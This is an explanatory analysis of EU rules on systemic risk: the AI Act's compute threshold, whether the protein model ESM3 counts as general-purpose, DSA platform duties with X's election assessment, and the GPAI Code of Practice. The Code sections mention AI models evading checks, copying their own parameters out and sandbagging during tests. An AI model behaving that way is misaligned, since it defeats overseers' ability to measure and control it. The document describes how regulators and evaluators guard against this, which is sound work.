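The July guidelines of the European Commission (2025) use a separate compute test for modified models. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, though this fraction is only indicative. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original's computation, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

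Few companies will reach this threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a modification would need more than 1.2 × 10²⁵. Training it further on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²², or 1/500 of that. Pinsent Masons reported that when the Commission consulted on a draft, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to bring a company into the stricter tier. The test keeps small firms out, but it measures computation rather than danger, so someone who removed a model's safeguards using little computation would not become a provider.

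### Has the Commission changed the compute threshold?

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still sets the training-compute threshold for AI models at the original 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission must change this figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but work on the wider criteria for systemic risk was not, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission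 had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews instead of occasional corrections.

It isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. As chips improve, more developers can afford to train models with 10²⁵ operations, so the stricter tier will include more models that are no longer among the most advanced. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But better training methods also let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold would also bring back the problem of coverage that changes over time, because the duties that apply to older models could end.

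Hacker and colleagues object to using compute as a proxy for systemic risk. A small AI system deep inside critical infrastructure could do great damage while staying far below the threshold, and a huge model would exceed it even if hardly anyone used it. The Commission can designate models based on their impact, which reduces the first problem, but only for general-purpose models. Providers' ability to rebut the classification may help with the second. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach.

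### ESM3: a dangerous model that may not be "general-purpose"

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to develop medicines, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 should have systemic-risk duties, but concludes that it probably does not have them at present.

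They assess the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning the agent into a weapon. They base these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk, and that getting materials and a laboratory remains hard. Their evidence is a stronger reason to make the provider assess the risk than to conclude that the risk is large.

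Before the 10²⁵ threshold becomes relevant, ESM3 must qualify as a general-purpose model, because only those can be classified as models with systemic risk. Article 3 requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality". ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether variety within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. However, the examples in Recital 99 are models that produce text, audio, images or video, which weighs against including it.

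The Commission's guidelines make ESM3's inclusion less likely. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the consultation draft had suggested 10²² operations. The Commission says it uses language as a criterion because no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. ESM3 does not produce human language, and the guidelines include models of physical systems among their examples of models that are not general-purpose.

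Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest ESM3 passes the compute part of this test, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. This appears to be a mistake, because the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. The higher figure must belong to a larger version. This weakens their case for the small version, which worries them most because anyone can download it. That version would fail both parts of the Commission's test. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, is a better candidate, but users can reach it only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

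Their broader argument holds despite the error. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. It would be odd to include these but exclude models that specialise in biology. The best reply is that lawmakers may have had in mind general models that can also handle biology. On that reading, the Act leaves specialised tools to other laws, which may not exist yet.

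Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under Annex XIII, preferably while revising its guidelines. Parliament and the Council could instead amend the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose, which would be more secure but much slower. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though these would not stop misuse by someone already in the EU. Changing the 10²⁵ threshold would not solve the problem, because a model that is not general-purpose stays outside the systemic-risk rules however much computation its training took.

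## What must the largest platforms do about systemic risk?

A company whose service the Commission has designated as very large must finish its first systemic-risk assessment by the day its extra duties begin. Every year after that, it must reassess the risks, take measures against them, pay an outside firm to audit its compliance, respond to the audit and publish the results. Articles 34 to 42 of the DSA also impose year-round duties, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements.

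### The yearly cycle

Under Article 34, the company must look for risks in all four categories, from illegal content to people's well-being, and assess how severe and probable each risk is. It must also examine how its own choices affect these risks, including its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and handling of data. The company must consider differences between regions and languages too, since a filter that detects threats in English may miss them in Estonian.

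The company must carry out an additional assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) gives TikTok Lite Rewards, which rewarded users for watching videos, as an example of what can happen when a company overlooks this step. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU.

Article 35 then requires the company to take measures that fit the risks it has found. The adopted text published by the Council of the EU lists eleven kinds. They include redesigning the service, changing its recommender systems, checking users' ages, labelling deepfakes and working with "trusted flaggers". These are expert organisations, and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. The company chooses among these measures and can use others. It must consider their effect on fundamental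 rights, because a stricter hate speech filter, for example, may also remove lawful political posts.

The audit under Article 37 covers the company's other DSA duties as well as those on systemic risk. The auditor must be independent. It cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Its opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" includes recommendations, and the company has one month to respond to them. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

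Under Article 42, the company must send the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinator its assessment, its measures, the audit report and its response to the audit as soon as they are ready. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators receive everything. It must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, in case regulators ask for them.

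Under this timetable, the public reads about risks months after the company assessed them. For example, X's assessment for July 2024 to June 2025 came out in late November 2025. The Commission may refuse requests for an earlier copy. In one case, it withheld an assessment that the platform had not yet published, partly to protect the ongoing audit. The European Ombudsman was not convinced that this justified a general presumption against disclosure.

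### Duties of means, not of result

The two central duties concern a company's conduct, not whether harm occurs. Article 34 requires it to assess risks "diligently", and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate them. Lawyers call these duties of means, like a surgeon's duty to operate with proper care without guaranteeing that the patient will recover.

The DSA therefore sets no maximum amount of disinformation or illegal content. A company has not necessarily broken the law if a foreign government manipulates an election through its platform, but it can breach Article 34 by failing to look for a risk, even if nothing goes wrong. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) likewise distinguishes a risk of harm from actual harm, and considers the risk enough to require measures.

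Results still matter because Article 35 requires measures to be "effective". A company will struggle to defend a measure that has no effect year after year, however much it spent. But someone has to measure the effect first, and the DSA does not specify how.

### Duties that apply all year round

Some other duties are easier to check because they require something specific. Under Article 38, every recommender system on a very large platform must have at least one option that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. On X, users who choose such an option typically see recent or popular posts, or only posts from accounts they follow. The article does not require the option without profiling to be the default.

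Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of advertisements. Each entry shows the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria for targeting it and how many people it reached. The platform must keep the entry for a year after it last showed the advertisement. A researcher can use the archive to check, for example, whether a gambling company aimed its advertisements at young adults. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisements.

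Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance, and lets them ask how a platform's algorithms work. It also gives researchers two routes to data for studying systemic risks in the EU:

- Vetted researchers can obtain data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show why they need it and publish their results free of charge.
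- Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can obtain data that is already visible on the service. They must meet most of the same conditions but need no academic affiliation.

The Digital Services Coordinator in the company's country of establishment decides who becomes a vetted researcher. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes to a data request. It can ask only if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to provide suitable data. The coordinator decides on the request for changes within another 15 days.

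Article 41 requires the company to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations. Their head reports directly to the company's top management body and cannot be removed without its approval. That body must itself review the company's approach to systemic risk at least once a year.

Article 36 covers crises, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission can order a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures and report on them. An order lasts at most three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The company chooses the measures, but the Commission can order it to reconsider them if they do not work.

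### A worked example: X and elections

X's August 2025 report contains 13 assessments, including one on elections and civic discourse. In each, X (2025) first rates the "inherent" risk, which is the risk if the platform had no safeguards. It then rates its safeguards, or "controls", and arrives at the "residual" risk that remains.

The elections entry names dangers such as false information, intimidation of voters, foreign interference and fake accounts. X rates them as follows:

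| Step | X's rating | Main reasons X gives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Possible | Slightly fewer national elections than in the previous year, and less risky ones |
| Severity | High | Politics is a popular topic, and false information combined with harassment can discourage people from taking part |
| Inherent risk | Medium | The combination of probability and severity |
| Controls | "Defined" | Established policies and documented procedures for elections |
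| Residual risk | Medium | The combination of inherent risk and controls |

X's main measure is its Civic Integrity policy, which it activates around elections. The policy covers content such as misleading information about how to vote. X labels posts that break the policy and keeps them out of search results and recommendations. Users can add context to misleading posts through Community Notes. X also shows people official voting information, prepares guidelines for each election and reviews its work afterwards.

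At the time of the report, X did not allow political advertising in the EU. The campaign group Global Witness had tested the ban by submitting advertisements with false information about polling stations and incitement to violence against immigrant voters, and X stopped all of them. This is the report's best evidence that an election measure works, but it does not cover ordinary posts.

The ratings are hard to check because the published version leaves out key figures, such as the number of posts X acted on. X rates the probability as moderate partly because elections account for a small share of the action it took on user reports. But user reports are a poor guide to covert manipulation, because people do not report fake accounts that have fooled them. X also considers the harm "possibly remediable" because it can add a note or a label, but this does not help someone who has already voted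 based on a false claim.

How X gets from inherent to residual risk is also puzzling. For both elections and "other fundamental rights", it rates the inherent risk as medium and its controls as "defined". Yet it rates the residual risk as medium for elections and low for other fundamental rights, and does not explain the difference in either entry.

The available audit findings concern X's risk management as a whole, not this entry. In 2024 FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on its analysis of risk factors and its mitigation measures. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X assessed the influence of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting their reach. X treated this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to consider whether it also created risk. The 2025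 elections entry again lists reduced reach only as a safeguard.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the period BDO examined ended on 30 June 2025, before X issued its August assessment. X therefore published its elections ratings without an auditor's conclusion on them.

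### The Board's reports on systemic risk

One company's assessment shows little about risks across the EU, so Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks and on best practices for reducing them. The first report came out on 18 November 2025.

For its report, the Board drew on the companies' assessments, audits and moderation reports, along with independent research and contributions from civil society, according to *First report of the Digital Services Committee on monitoring systemic risks online*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The main findings concerned mental health, the protection of minors and new technologies such as generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The report also described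 what companies do about the risks. Some use software to detect emojis that drug dealers use as code.

In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Watolla (2026) argues that the Board mostly compiled what companies and civil-society groups had written. The Board did not show which sources supported which claims, or compare how common the risks were across services and countries. It listed the companies' measures without assessing whether they worked, and declined to name best practices although the DSA requires it to.

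Watolla's own comparison of social networks' 2024 assessments best supports this criticism. Google used no scale for severity, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 after them, while Pinterest rated illegal content medium risk before safeguards and low risk after. A reader cannot tell from these ratings which service has the greater remaining risk. The Board could have helped by translating them into a common scale.

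The Board's report describes possible harms rather than documented ones. The Board states that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". Watolla quotes this statement but seems to misread it, objecting that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised. A better objection is that readers learn little about how much harm has occurred.

Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) adds that the Board largely adopted the companies' view that the problem is bad actors misusing a neutral service. Companies may also take the lack of benchmarks to mean that small procedural improvements are enough.

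The Board's second report, of 1 July 2026, addresses some of these criticisms. It covers 25 services, quotes individual companies' assessments and groups measures by type of service. It includes risks that companies had not identified, if several independent experts had corroborated them. It also states that business models aimed at keeping people online longer may lead to designs that aggravate risks, especially for minors. But the Board again declined to call any measure a "best" or even "good" practice, so companies still lack the benchmarks that Article 35 envisages. It also stated that companies should not treat the report as guidance on compliance.

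### Has harmful content fallen?

To tell whether the DSA has reduced harmful content, researchers would need to measure how often users saw such content before and after the duties began, using the same method both times. They would also need a comparison, such as the same platform outside the EU, to separate the law's effect from other changes. Counting the posts a platform removes is not enough, because removals may double when its filters improve or when there is twice as much harmful content.

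The published assessments lack the data for such a test. Liberties and EPD reviewed what Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025 about elections and civic discourse. They rated how well outsiders could judge the effect of the measures, on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". Meta scored "very weak", and Google and LinkedIn scored "weak". The companies described many measures but gave no starting values, no measurable outcomes and no estimate of what would have happened without them.

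X, for example, reports that new measures led to a "significant decline" in accounts that broke its rules on manipulation and spam, but it does not say how large the decline was. To interpret a figure, readers would also need to know whether X had changed how it looked for such accounts.

Studies of individual elections face the same lack of data. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* examined the Romanian presidential election in late 2024 and the German federal and Polish presidential elections the following winter and spring. It concluded that outsiders still knew too little about what happened on the platforms to judge whether the companies' measures were sufficient.

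The European Commission (2026) is more confident and told the European Parliament that the risk assessments "clearly lead to improvements". "Improvements" could mean better assessments, more safeguards or less harm. The assessments provide some evidence of more safeguards but do not show that users now see less harmful content.

### Do platforms mark their own work?

Under the DSA, the company defines the risks, chooses the scale for rating them, does the rating itself and selects the measures to reduce them. It also chooses and pays the auditor. Critics say this lets companies describe their risks in ways that suit them.

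There is good evidence that the platforms have used this freedom. According to the digital-rights group EFF, TikTok spent eight pages of one report on elections and civic discourse, but its definition of the risk did not mention coordinated fake accounts or manipulation of its recommender system. The Commission's later investigation of TikTok focused on these risks. Meta counted 122 risks on Facebook and Instagram, but Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Disinformation* reports finding no clear list of them. The civil-society group ECNL (2026) points out that in another report TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing how it had reached that rating.

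The case for having the company assess its own risks first is that it knows its systems best, and a regulator would need far more staff to examine every new feature itself. The company also commits in writing to a position that others can test, so the objection to self-assessment is strongest if nobody outside the company can test that position properly.

Auditors should be the first to check platforms' risk assessments, but their early work on systemic risk was cautious. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether companies had a documented process and had linked their measures to the risks. They rarely asked whether the company had judged a risk correctly. Most opinions on systemic-risk duties were "positive" or "positive with comments", and X was the only company to receive negative ones. The DSA gives auditors no settled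 standard for a good assessment, which partly explains their caution.

Audit results look much harsher once the DSA's other duties are included. Almost all of the 19 audit reports in the first round contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, reports that content moderation duties, including those on handling users' complaints and working with trusted flaggers, drew the most negative opinions in the second round. Auditors are evidently willing to criticise companies when the duty is specific.

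Researchers can test whether a company's account of its risks is true, which auditors tend to avoid. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with evidence from American lawsuits about harm to minors. It found critical gaps between what the companies told the public about the risks and what they did about them. Data obtained under Article 40 of the DSA, rather than through lawsuits, could make such comparisons routine, and the Board expects that data to strengthen future reports.

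The Commission is the most powerful check on how companies rate their own risks. It sees the unedited reports, can demand internal data and can fine a company whose assessment was not diligent or whose measures were inadequate. The strength of this check depends on how often the Commission uses its powers, and it cannot investigate every risk on every service.

The Commission's investigations can also weaken the audits. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditors have not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. In the first round of audits, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their systemic-risk duties,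 because the Commission was investigating. As a result, the public learns the least from auditors about the companies that worry the Commission most. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel doubts that the DSA allows auditors to withhold opinions for this reason. The Commission could settle the question by telling auditors what it expects, but it had not done so as of December 2025.

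## What must the providers of the most capable AI models do?

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the model before release and for as long as it is on the market, whereas a very large platform reports on its risks once a year while its service is running. The AI Act states the provider's duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes in much more detail how to fulfil them.

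### Duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the article with the amendments of July 2026, lists four duties for providers of all general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
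- have a copyright policy, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' objections to the use of their works;
- publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose developers publish the parameters and let anyone use, change and share them. Models with systemic risk are not exempt. Publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

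### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for the stricter tier:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave harmfully;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
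- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is too great to accept, but the Code of Practice deals with both questions. Independent experts drafted it in four working groups, three of which dealt only with models with systemic risk, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the EU AI Act's *Article 56*.

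The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. It sets out ten commitments for companies that sign the Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

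### The company's framework

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a large model. On 1 February 2027 it notifies the Commission that the model will pass the compute threshold. It plans to release the model on 1 September.

The company must approve a Safety and Security Framework by 1 March, four weeks after the notification. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It also includes an estimate of when one of the company's models will exceed the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

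The framework also identifies the people responsible. In one arrangement that the Code accepts as sufficient, a senior executive monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. One possible sign of this, according to the Code, is that the company does not retaliate against staff for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that the staff reasonably believe to be true.

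During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the total computation used doubles. If the results are worrying, it must look more closely. Whatever the results, it must complete a full risk assessment before release.

### Which risks must the company look for?

The Code requires every signatory to assess four "specified" systemic risks:

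- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it evades their checks or copies itself to other computers.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding flaws in software and writing the code to exploit them.
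- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The Code mentions long conversations in which people cannot detect the influence.

The company must also look for other systemic risks from its model, starting with five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company then checks whether each risk it has identified meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

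In the example, the company finds that its new model shows the same bias as its older, weaker ones, and concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk in the Act's sense. The company makes this initial decision itself, but it must explain to the AI Office how it identified its risks.

For each risk that remains on the list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, a person with basic training in biology might use the model to plan how to produce a pathogen.

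### Measuring the risks

The company first gathers evidence that does not depend on its model, such as scientific literature, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. It then tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

A test can easily understate what a model can do. The model may refuse a dangerous request that it would answer if a user phrased it differently, or it may lack a tool that users will later give it. Testers must therefore try as hard as a realistic attacker would, for example by training the model further so that it stops refusing. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during a test. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

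One method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. In the example, the company asks volunteers with basic biology training to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. The company lets half of them use the model. If that half does much better, the model could probably help with the dangerous procedure too.

The final estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Two companies can therefore rate similar risks on different scales, as the platforms did in their DSA assessments.

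### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so the company has to decide in advance what would count as more dangerous. The company in the example might use these tiers for biological risk:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the company does |
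|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain published methods | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | Help people with basic training plan steps they could not plan alone | Also filter questions and answers, and limit some functions to vetted users |
| 3 | Guide such people through the whole process | Withhold the model until better safeguards exist |

The volunteers who used the model did better than the others, but the result falls just short of tier 2. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after the assessment, and users may get around safeguards. The company therefore treats the model as tier 2, adds the safeguards and repeats the assessment.

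A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw it if already on the market. This commitment is stronger than any in Article 35 of the DSA, which requires platforms to take effective measures but does not require them to hold back a service until its risks are acceptable.

The company still sets the standard it has to meet, because the Code does not fix a maximum level of risk. A company with lenient tiers can therefore release a model that a stricter company would withhold. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this much discretion could weaken the constraints on providers. The main safeguard is that the company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can compare them with those of other companies.

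### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The Code lets the company choose its safety measures, provided they also work against people who try to get around them. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers, and giving access to a small group of users first. Which measures work depends on how the company releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's servers protects very little if anyone can download the model's parameters.

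Security measures aim to stop someone from stealing the parameters and running the model without safeguards. The company must specify which attackers it is defending against, and these must include skilled outsiders not working for a state. The Code defines such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It does not explicitly mention attacks by states, although "other expected threat actors" could include them.

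The company must also defend against insiders, including employees and any AI model that might copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. The Code lists measures such as encrypting stored parameters, keeping a register of every copy and checking the background of staff with access. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download, since stealing it would give an attacker little new capability.

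### The model report

The company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the day of release, 1 September in the example. The report has to justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It also covers:

- how the company trained the model, how it expects people to use it and how it intends the model to behave;
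- the test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples matter because a summary score can hide a faulty test. If a model scored badly in biology only because a software error cut off its answers, someone who reads the sampled answers may notice the error.

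The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 September, if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. If the model remains one of the company's most capable, the company must submit an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. If a planned change to the model would undermine the company's original justification, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

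The public sees much less than it does under the DSA. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework and model report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would help attackers. Secrecy is easier to justify for a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons than for a platform's election policy, but as a result outsiders can rarely check whether a company's risk tiers are reasonable.

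### External evaluators

In addition to the company's own tests, independent experts must evaluate the model before release, with enough time, information and computing power to do so. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because it shows most clearly what the model can do.

A company can skip external evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, though it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with respect to that risk. For this, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must see no new way for it to cause the harm.

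Under the second exception, any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is a weak point, because an old model could qualify even if nobody had looked hard for problems with it.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not sue or otherwise punish them for their findings as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

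### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report runs from the day the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
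| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose the company learns on 11 October that criminals used its model to break into a power company's network. Its first report is due by 16 October. If the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption to the power supply, the deadline is 13 October.

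Providers have more time to report a death than a data breach. The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly the damage could spread more than how bad it is, since a stolen model can reach new attackers within hours.

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. It must then send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

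### Should fundamental rights have equal weight?

The four specified risks get stricter treatment than all others. The company must treat them as systemic and set measurable tiers for them. For any other risk, it first decides whether the risk is systemic, and it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The drafting of the Code led to a dispute over whether risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, should have the same weight as the four.

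Supporters of equal weight can point to Article 3(65) of the Act, which names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety without ranking them. They can also argue that a company has little reason to add a risk to its own list if doing so means more work and possibly a delayed release. Hacker and colleagues' view that discrimination at scale is a systemic risk also supports equal weight.

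The case for a shorter mandatory list relies on another part of the same definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models also discriminate, and the evidence on whether bias grows with capability is mixed, whereas a more capable model is more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Discrimination also depends heavily on how people use a model. A provider can test for bias, but it cannot know how a bank in another country will use the model's answers to judge loan applicants. The GDPR and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply more directly to that decision.

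For now, the last argument is weaker than it looks, because the high-risk rules for such uses do not start until December 2027. The requirement of specific capabilities also does not separate the two groups cleanly, because harmful manipulation is on the mandatory list even though weaker models can manipulate people too.

The final text is a compromise. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they search for risks, and the Code lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk. They must also report serious incidents that involve breaches of fundamental-rights law. But they can still conclude that none of these risks is systemic. There is a case for leaving discrimination off a list based on capabilities, but it is harder to justify letting each company decide, largely out of public view, whether the risk is systemic. Making companies publish their reasons for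 rejecting each risk would address much of the criticism without requiring capability tiers for discrimination.

### Who signed, and what does it change?

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, which can limit their commitment to the duties in Article 53 if they have no model with systemic risk.

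xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign and is not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also absent, though a missing name does not by itself prove a refusal.

| Choice | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Sign the Code | The company can use the Code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55 |
| Sign only the safety chapter (xAI) | The company can use the Code for Article 55, but must show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties |
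| Do not sign (Meta) | The same legal duties apply, and the company must show by other adequate means that it meets them |

The AI Act's duties therefore bind Meta as much as OpenAI, but how a company proves that it complies depends on whether it has signed the Code. Signatories can follow a method that the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as adequate, while other companies have to design their own and persuade the Commission that it works. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

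Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, under which the law would treat a provider as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. Under Articles 53 and 55, that presumption comes only from following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider can rely on the Code until such a standard exists, but Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's opening pages that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had breached Article 55, for example because its evaluations were poor.

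The Commission can also no longer give the Code "general validity" in the EU. The original Article 56 allowed it to do this by approving a code through an implementing act, which suggested an effect beyond the signatories. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI removed this power in July 2026. The Commission can still adopt binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but it has found this one adequate.

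### Do existing benchmarks cover the listed capabilities?

The Code lists 14 kinds of capability that can be sources of systemic risk, including cyberattack skills, long-term planning and the ability to evade human oversight. Developers usually report their models' abilities through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks test what the Code lists.

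The researchers took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias. They used a language model to assign each question to the Code's categories of capabilities and tendencies, and checked the results against human experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions.

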